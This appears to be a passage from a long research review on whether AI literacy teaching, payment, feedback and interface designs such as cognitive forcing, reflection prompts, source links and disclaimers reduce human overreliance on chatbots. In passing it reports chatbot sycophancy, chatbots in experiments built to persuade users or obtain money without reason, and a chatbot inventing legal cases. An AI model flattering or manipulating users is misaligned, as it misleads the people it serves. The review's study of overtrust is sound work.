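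Chiang and Yin's warning let people know which answers to doubt, namely those about unfamiliar data. Learning that ChatGPT predicts the next word doesn't help people spot a wrong answer to a maths puzzle, because ChatGPT produces right and wrong solutions in the same way. This may explain why the Estonian lesson failed. But the experiments also used different people, tasks and AI systems, and Morrill and Noetel's success is hard to attribute to either kind of content because their text was broader. A fair test would randomly assign people to learn either how a chatbot works or when it fails, and then give everyone the same questions.

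Teaching when a chatbot fails requires knowing when it fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for types of question that would be worth warning people about. They used two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

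A group of questions has high coverage if it accounts for many of the model's mistakes, and a high error ratio if the model often gets questions in that group wrong. Stringham and colleagues required an error ratio of at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. On a set of school maths problems, five groups met this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one group met it for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of the errors. A lesson on that group would be easy to remember, but it would not cover almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's mistakes. If better models make rarer and more scattered errors, there will be fewer simple rules to teach.

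Even a good rule about when to avoid a chatbot can make pupils give up some correct answers. Suppose they learn not to use one for linear equations, where its error ratio is 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. Following the rule is worthwhile if they can solve the equations themselves, but otherwise it may leave them worse off.

This may be why an earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues failed. They taught people where GPT-3.5-turbo tends to go wrong on exam questions, but people's accuracy with its help did not improve. A similar lesson did help people who were classifying images with a different AI system. In Stringham and colleagues' user study, teaching made people better at predicting when the model would fail, but their accuracy with its help again did not improve, perhaps because people can rightly suspect an answer and still be unable to find a better one.

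Another approach is to teach people which questions not to ask a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, a set of images, or neither. Those who saw the animation or images became less willing to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, but remained about as willing to ask low-risk ones. This is encouraging because they learned to distinguish between questions instead of avoiding ChatGPT altogether. However, the trial measured what people intended to ask, which may differ from what they actually ask.

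### Longer lessons in the classroom

Four minutes of reading is very little teaching. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They then practised in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would work, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt.

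Two days later, these pupils and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
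| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who took the workshop accepted fewer incomplete prompts than those who didn't, and nearly as many complete ones. This looks more like better judgement than the Estonian result does, although the difference in $d'$ (0.53 with the workshop, 0.28 without) was not statistically significant. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt was complete, as they should. Practice may explain these results, since the pupils rehearsed the decisions they later had to make.

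However, the school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The analysis also treated pupils as independent of their classmates, even though they share teachers and lessons, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than the rest, their absence raised the workshop group's average.

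The pupils also answered questions about ChatGPT, including whether they knew its limits and found it reliable. Their answers had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01), so a school that evaluated the workshop only by asking pupils how they felt about AI would have learned very little.

Some studies of AI literacy courses measure understanding instead. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students built their own language models, and the share who attributed a model's errors to its training data rose from 13% before the classes to 38% after. They understood the errors better, but students who can explain why chatbots make mistakes can still fail to notice them.

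Lessons could also reduce the harm from overtrust without making people less trusting, by changing what the chatbot writes. Chatbots tend to echo their users' views, which is called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final ranking. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. Training in how to write prompts made the chatbot copy fewer of their mistakes, but did not stop the errors from spreading.

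### Lessons against persuasion

Larger trials have tested whether AI literacy protects people against persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 Americans to watch a video on the history of AI or to play a language model in training. The players guessed the next word in a sentence, imitated example answers and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward. Afterwards, each participant talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without stating a reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

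Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99). Teaching people how models work can therefore change what they do, though the upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect. The tutorial also covered persuasion and had players write persuasive messages about losing weight, and that part may explain most of the difference.

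Giving to Save the Children is not a mistake, so becoming harder to persuade in general is not protection against overtrust. The amounts people paid suggest that players distinguished somewhat between the two requests. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the control group did (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot designed to get money for nothing ($43 against $61). But these figures cover only people the chatbot persuaded, and those people may have differed between the two groups.

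In two experiments by Orchinik and Rand with 3,208 participants in total, a short paragraph of warning roughly halved political persuasion by a chatbot, reducing the change in attitudes by about two points out of 100. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100 relative to the control group. People apparently became more careful in one conversation without turning against chatbots in general. The topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so nobody knows whether the warning would also have made people resist a chatbot that was telling them the truth. Orchinik and Rand name this as a question for further research.

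Research on false news gives more reason to think that lessons can help people judge what to trust. In psychological inoculation, people see or produce weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise the tricks later. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 such experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. It also cites five experiments in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

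It is unclear how well inoculation would carry over to chatbots. False headlines often use emotional language or other tricks that inoculation teaches people to notice. When a chatbot gets a tax deadline wrong by mistake, there is no trick to notice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies the method to AI literacy, argues that people have to experience AI's failures themselves, not just learn facts about them.

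It is also unclear how long the benefits of such lessons last. Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin, in *Rhyme or reason*, note that little is known about the longer-term effects of media literacy lessons. The AI literacy trials measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether a lesson taught once a year would keep working until the next one. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before their conversation, Fan and colleagues collected all their data within two days, and the French pupils took their test two days after the workshop.

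### Does experience teach people when to doubt?

Experience with chatbots may not replace lessons, because people can learn from a chatbot's mistake only if they find out about it. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and a user notices only one of the errors. The chatbot will seem to be right 99% of the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, participants never found out which answers were wrong, and they thought more highly of ChatGPT after using it for 20 problems than before.

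Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks to see what they learned from a chatbot about spotting fake news. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot running GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

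Talking with the chatbot immediately raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points. They changed their minds in 81% of the conversations where they had started out wrong, and almost never when they had started out right.

This did not make people better at judging news by themselves. When they judged new items straight after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items. The week 0 score comes from after people's first session with the chatbot, although MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes it as their performance before the study. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance (p = 0.127).

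The study doesn't show that the chatbot caused the decline, because it had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without one. People may have become bored, or tired after long conversations, or the later items may have been harder. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause. Each person also judged only four new items per session.

About a quarter of the participants felt that they were improving while their performance declined, according to MIT News. People tended to be better at spotting fake items unaided when the chatbot had asked more guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46), and worse when it had given away the answer at the start (−0.31). But the researchers did not assign these conversation styles at random, and participants who were already thoughtful may have prompted the chatbot to ask more questions.

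The study measured how well people judged news, not how much they trusted the chatbot, and it gave them almost no chance to learn when to doubt the chatbot. Before the study began, Rani and colleagues tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so following it was nearly always the right decision for participants. Repeating the experiment with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, and telling only half of the participants when it was wrong, would be more informative.

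Teachers can expose students to more AI errors by using weaker language models, as a university course did in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026). By the middle of the course, students' trust in AI differed between the three teaching conditions (p = 0.026), and students in all three described learning from mistakes they had caught. One said that having to think first made AI seem like a tool for double-checking. The comparison involved only about 40 students, and a difference in trust doesn't show whose trust was more accurate. But this approach can at least give people feedback that they rarely get from ordinary use.

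### What laws and curricula require

Governments have begun to require AI literacy without waiting for better evidence on whether teaching it reduces overtrust. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has made organisations that supply AI systems, or use them in their work, responsible for their staff's AI literacy. The original wording required them to take measures to ensure a sufficient level.

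In 2026 the EU weakened this duty through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved them in June, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). They took effect at the end of July, according to a Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *El AI Act te exige formar en IA desde febrero* (2026). Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, suited to each person's role, training and context, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Since 2 August, national authorities have been able to ask for evidence of these measures.

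Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus as a whole "more cosmetic than real". The new wording of Article 4 matters in principle, because it replaces a duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort. In practice, the old duty would also have been hard to enforce, since self-ratings of AI literacy barely agree with tests of it. An employer could now presumably show effort with a short text like the Estonian one and a record of who read it. That record would not establish whether employees had become better at catching errors or had only started to reject more correct answers.

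Article 14 of the Act addresses overtrust directly. It requires that people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to remain aware of automation bias. But people can still show a bias they are aware of. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the older research that instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A trial with physicians could not show whether a 20-hour AI literacy course had helped, because all of them had taken it.

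The European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for schools in May 2025. One of its competences is evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output. This is very close to what the experiments measure, and participants in the French workshop practised something similar. Other competences cover topics such as AI's energy use and its effects on society. Pupils may have good reasons to learn about these, but there is no trial evidence that doing so would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers.

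Training has the best support when it is specific, teaching people when a system fails and what a failure looks like, and giving them practice at deciding what to do about it. Article 4 leaves room for this, since employers are meant to consider each person's role. A law firm could teach its lawyers that chatbots invent precedents, and that a case they can't find in any database probably doesn't exist. Steven Schwartz needed to know this when he searched for *Varghese* and found nothing. A firm could also check whether the lesson had lasted by putting an invented case in a practice brief six months later.

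## Do incentives, feedback and interface changes protect more than literacy does?

Lessons are meant to change what people know about chatbots. Employers and software designers can also change the conditions in which people use them, by rewarding accuracy, revealing mistakes or altering how answers appear on screen. For example, a law firm can test its lawyers by hiding an invented case in a practice brief, and give them feedback by telling them afterwards whether they missed it.

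### Paying people to be right

Shaw and Nave combined payment and feedback in their third experiment, which again used reasoning puzzles and an optional, unreliable chatbot. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. The other 212 got neither payment nor feedback.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
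|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the one problem that came without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who got payment and feedback accepted more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so they were not just more suspicious. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers ($d'$) was about 1.22, compared with 0.31 in the other group. But they still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers. Each person had the chatbot for only six problems, which gave them little time to learn from its mistakes.

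Most of the improvement may have come from working harder on the puzzles. Rejection of wrong answers and success on the problem without a chatbot both rose by 22 percentage points. People who opened the chatbot once or never also improved, from 44.7% to 64.6%. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs five cents will reject a chatbot's answer of ten cents, even if they know nothing about chatbots. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

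### When effort can't supply the answer

Money should help less when people can't work out the answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In most of the five experiments, they also tested whether money made people more careful. Participants with money at stake won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

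The table shows the third of these studies, in which 843 people each answered six questions. Participants with money at stake got a reminder of the rules before every question.

| | No AI | AI available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

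With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and gave more correct answers. They also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

If the percentages of correct answers cover all six questions, people with AI and money at stake answered 76% of questions wrongly and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. In an earlier study in the series, access to AI roughly doubled people's confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5 with money at stake.

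Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people couldn't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right might reasonably expect it to know the colour of a uniform, and several leading models got most of these questions right when the researchers checked. The results show that people rarely declined to answer once they had an answer to copy, but they don't show that this was irrational. People also rarely declined when the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results (7% with money at stake, compared with 39% without AI).

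Two differences between the sets of experiments probably explain why payment seemed to help more with the puzzles. Shaw and Nave added feedback, and their participants could solve the puzzles by thinking. Marcoccia and colleagues changed only the payment, and participants who hadn't noticed the uniform in the film couldn't work out the answer by thinking harder. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments also can't measure how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, because the AI gave almost no right answers, and participants would have improved their scores just by trusting it less.

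Higher stakes don't always make people careful outside the laboratory either. The lawyer Steven Schwartz's professional reputation should have been a stronger incentive than 20 cents, but he submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and got no feedback on them until afterwards.

### Making people think first

An interface can also force people to think before or while they see advice, a technique called cognitive forcing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice, and later researchers often build on their experiment.

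The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the simple versions of the interface, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds.

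When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the simple versions followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the forcing versions followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found it in 49% of the same cases, so forcing undid only part of the harm.

Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same with forcing (57%) as with the simple versions (56%), so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Since a quarter of its suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people accepted about 72% of the right suggestions with the simple versions and 67% with forcing. On these rough figures, forcing made people more suspicious and also somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ($d'$ rose from 0.22 to 0.49).

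The experiment also found that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and her colleagues split participants at the median need-for-cognition score.

| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | Simple versions | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition | 77% | 57% |
| Low need for cognition | 50% | 37% |

Overreliance fell by 20 percentage points in the first group and 13 in the second, and only the first fall was statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the groups benefited differently, because the 7-point gap between the two falls has a margin of error of about 20 points, based on the published standard errors. Both groups also got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 points.

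The table also shows that people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, followed the wrong suggestions more often than other people did, with both kinds of interface. Part of the reason is that people with a low need for cognition more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested. Even so, these figures are a reason to be cautious about citing the experiment as evidence that need for cognition protects people from overreliance.

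Forcing also had drawbacks. One version made people wait half a minute for every suggestion, and people with a high need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing versions less than the simple ones.

### Later tests of forcing

Some later experiments have been less encouraging. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. An AI system judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly, closer to a good modern system's accuracy than the 75% in the meal experiment.

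In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's judgement automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it 26.5% of the time. Having to ask made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they benefited less from the AI on pairs that it got right. They were more likely to follow its advice when they had asked for it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

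In another experiment, 86 people first made their own decision about some pairs, and saw the AI's judgement only if it disagreed with theirs. When a person and the AI made the same mistake, which happened for about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong, nothing prompted the person to look again. Counting these cases, people ended up agreeing with about 38% of the AI's wrong judgements, compared with 28% when they saw its judgements from the start.

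They also rejected fewer of the AI's correct judgements, so their overall accuracy was slightly but not significantly higher (93.2% against 92.3%). Counting only the wrong advice that people saw and accepted would have shown less overreliance, even though these participants agreed with more of the AI's mistakes.

Forcing may also fail in professional settings. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

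### Prompts to reflect

Asking people specific questions about an answer might work better than making them wait for it. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* tested this with students who answered a question, discussed it with ChatGPT and then answered again. Before their final answer, half of those who used ChatGPT also had to respond briefly in writing to three prompts. These asked what their own reason for the answer was, which part of ChatGPT's explanation was supported by evidence rather than just fluent, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

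Students who answered the prompts accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, while those without the prompts accepted 62.4% (odds ratio 0.40). Students with the prompts spent 105 seconds on each of the 24 tasks, compared with 86 seconds for the others. All of the students learned whether their final answers were right, but this feedback alone was evidently not enough to keep those without the prompts from accepting most of the wrong advice.

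According to the paper, the prompts helped students tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because students continued to accept the right ones. But the published averages can't all be correct. In the group without prompts, ChatGPT was right 66.3% of the time, and students' final answers matched its recommendation on 59% of tasks. Since these students accepted 62.4% of the wrong recommendations, they could have accepted only about 57% of the right ones. They would then have answered at most 51% of the tasks correctly, but the paper reports 72.4%. The figures for the group with prompts conflict in the same way.

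If the accuracy figures are correct and the 59% is the mistake, students accepted at least 90% of the right recommendations without the prompts and at least 82% with them. These are minimums, so acceptance of right advice may have fallen or stayed the same. The fall in acceptance of wrong advice is large and would be valuable if it holds up, but it is unclear from the published numbers whether students became better at judging the advice or partly just more suspicious of it.

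Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts on longer answers. They asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans for five writing tasks and its drafts, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

People prompted to examine assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and people prompted to consider changes overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who had no prompts. The experiment therefore suggests that some prompts are better than others, but it doesn't show that any is better than no prompt. People rated the combination of both prompts the most helpful, although it did not produce the best results.

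A further analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, makes the study harder to interpret. In that analysis, examining assumptions was associated with *less* accurate reviews than having no prompts (odds ratio 0.45). But the effect of the task also reversed. Participants had reviewed the flawed drafts less accurately than the sound ones, yet in the adjusted results they did better on the flawed ones, possibly because accurate and inaccurate reviews were coded the wrong way round. If so, examining assumptions roughly doubled the odds of an accurate review. Until someone checks this, the study isn't good evidence for or against the prompts.

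### Can people think hard and still be misled?

Buçinca and another group of colleagues have since found evidence against the usual argument for forcing, which is that people accept wrong answers because they don't engage with them. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person. Sometimes they saw an AI recommendation with an explanation, and sometimes they saw only the explanation and had to draw their own conclusion.

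Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more about exercise than those who also saw recommendations, which suggests they thought about what they read. They also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. In an earlier experiment, the correlation between how much people learned and how much they overrelied was only 0.008.

An engaged reader can find a misleading explanation convincing, as many people who read deceptive explanations of news headlines in Danry and colleagues' experiment probably did. The evidence is inconclusive, because both differences in the second experiment were only just significant (p = 0.04 for each). The explanations also included a fact in favour of one set of exercises, which people may have read as a recommendation. But if the finding is right, making people think about a chatbot's answer will help mainly when they have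 the knowledge or sources to see what is wrong with it.

The same researchers had more success with software that varied the kind of help it gave from question to question. The software usually showed the AI's recommendation or explanation when the AI was right, and often showed nothing when the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75% of the questions right with this system, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition also beat the AI, by 77% to 73%.

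Participants here avoided mistakes mostly because they never saw the bad advice, so the system protected them without improving their judgment. The method also requires a sign of when the AI is likely to be wrong. Chatbot developers may struggle to get one, and if they had it, the chatbot could use it to say when it doesn't know.

Hiding advice behind a button has more uneven effects. In the data the researchers used to design the system, people with a low need for cognition, meaning they dislike mental effort, clicked to see the AI's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for other people. A button may therefore protect them from wrong answers, but it will also stop them from seeing many right ones.

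### Sources, warnings and disclaimers

Links to sources let people check a chatbot's answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictitious chatbot Theta, links helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Most chatbots already explain their answers, so the more realistic test is adding links to explanations. This raised $d'$, a measure of how well people told the answers apart, from −0.17 to 0.10, a smaller gain than from adding links to answers without explanations.

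Links also slowed people down. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people spent an average of 1.39 minutes on the question if the answer included links and 0.89 minutes if it didn't. People who opened a link spent about twice as long on a question as those who had links but ignored them. Most participants never opened one, so only a minority got the benefit of reading the sources.

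Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 on a seven-point scale, versus 4.92 without links or explanations). Kim and colleagues found that the links in their experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate. A chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented sources could make people just as confident without helping them find its mistakes.

Explanations without links are a poor safeguard, but they can help if they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The contradictions in some of Theta's explanations may have helped people for the same reason. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers try highlighting such contradictions for users, but the experiment didn't test that.

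In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three changes to a chatbot's answers: adding a disclaimer that told people to verify the advice, highlighting uncertain words, and giving reasoning without stating the answer. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult questions from the Law School Admission Test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered by themselves, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

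These changes mostly reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's decisions about when to rely on the advice, and only on the law-school questions. A plausible reason is that people can recheck an argument but can't easily verify an estimate of 856 jellybeans when many of them are out of sight. There were only two questions of each kind, so the difference could also be due to the particular questions used.

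Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. To use the highlights properly, people would have to know that they show the model's uncertainty about each individual word, which may have little to do with whether its conclusion is right. When the answer was left out, people were better at sticking to their own correct judgements but took significantly longer. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after making the wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after making the right one.

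Case-specific warnings can help people decide which answers to doubt, while a general disclaimer applies equally to every answer. The 2026 trial of behavioural nudges with 72 AI-trained physicians combined case-specific warnings with information about the AI's accuracy. This raised scores by 7.6 points, on top of any benefit from the physicians' AI training. They may have rejected more bad advice, made better use of good advice, or both. The benefit in practice would also depend on how often the warnings appeared on the right cases.

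### How do the effects compare with teaching?

Only a few of these results can reasonably be compared with those of a lesson in AI literacy. Lessons against persuasion changed people's attitudes or donations, and the study of the French workshop measured whether pupils accepted incomplete prompts. Puppart and Aru gave Estonian pupils a short text and recorded how many right and wrong answers the pupils accepted, so their results are more comparable. The table shows the changes in percentage points and in $d'$, with estimates where the papers don't give the figures directly.

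| Study | Measure | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Payment and feedback | −22 | +5 | +0.91 |
| *To Trust or to Think* | Cognitive forcing | −16 | −5 | +0.27 |
| Kim and colleagues | Links added to explanations | −6 | +2 | +0.27 |
| Kokje and colleagues | Deciding first, advice only on disagreement | +9 | +2 | −0.10 |
| Puppart and Aru | Text on AI literacy | −7 | −18 | −0.36 |

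The first and last rows are the most comparable, since both experiments used reasoning puzzles and about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Payment with feedback appears to have worked much better than the text, but the Estonian experiment was so small that the text's true effect on wrong answers could have been just as large. With the text, pupils also rejected many more right answers, which is stronger evidence against it.

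In the student experiment with reflection prompts, students who rated their AI literacy one standard deviation higher had about 19% lower odds of accepting a wrong recommendation, while the prompts lowered the odds by 60%. If both estimates are right, matching the effect of the prompts would take an advantage of more than four standard deviations in self-rated literacy. But the researcher assigned only the prompts at random, and self-ratings are a poor measure of AI literacy, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a good course would achieve.

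Lessons may still take less time than reflection prompts in the long run, because a lesson is taken once and prompts add time whenever they appear, even when the answer is already right. Reading the Estonian text took about 3.4 minutes longer than reading the control text. At 18 extra seconds per task, the prompts would add that much time after about 11 tasks, and they would take about 400 tasks to add up to the two-hour French workshop. *To Trust or to Think* proposes showing prompts only when they are likely to improve the decision, which again requires some way of predicting when the AI is wrong.

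Interface changes can reach people who would never take a course, but only if those people keep using the interface. Participants in these experiments couldn't switch to another chatbot that answered immediately, but most people at home can.
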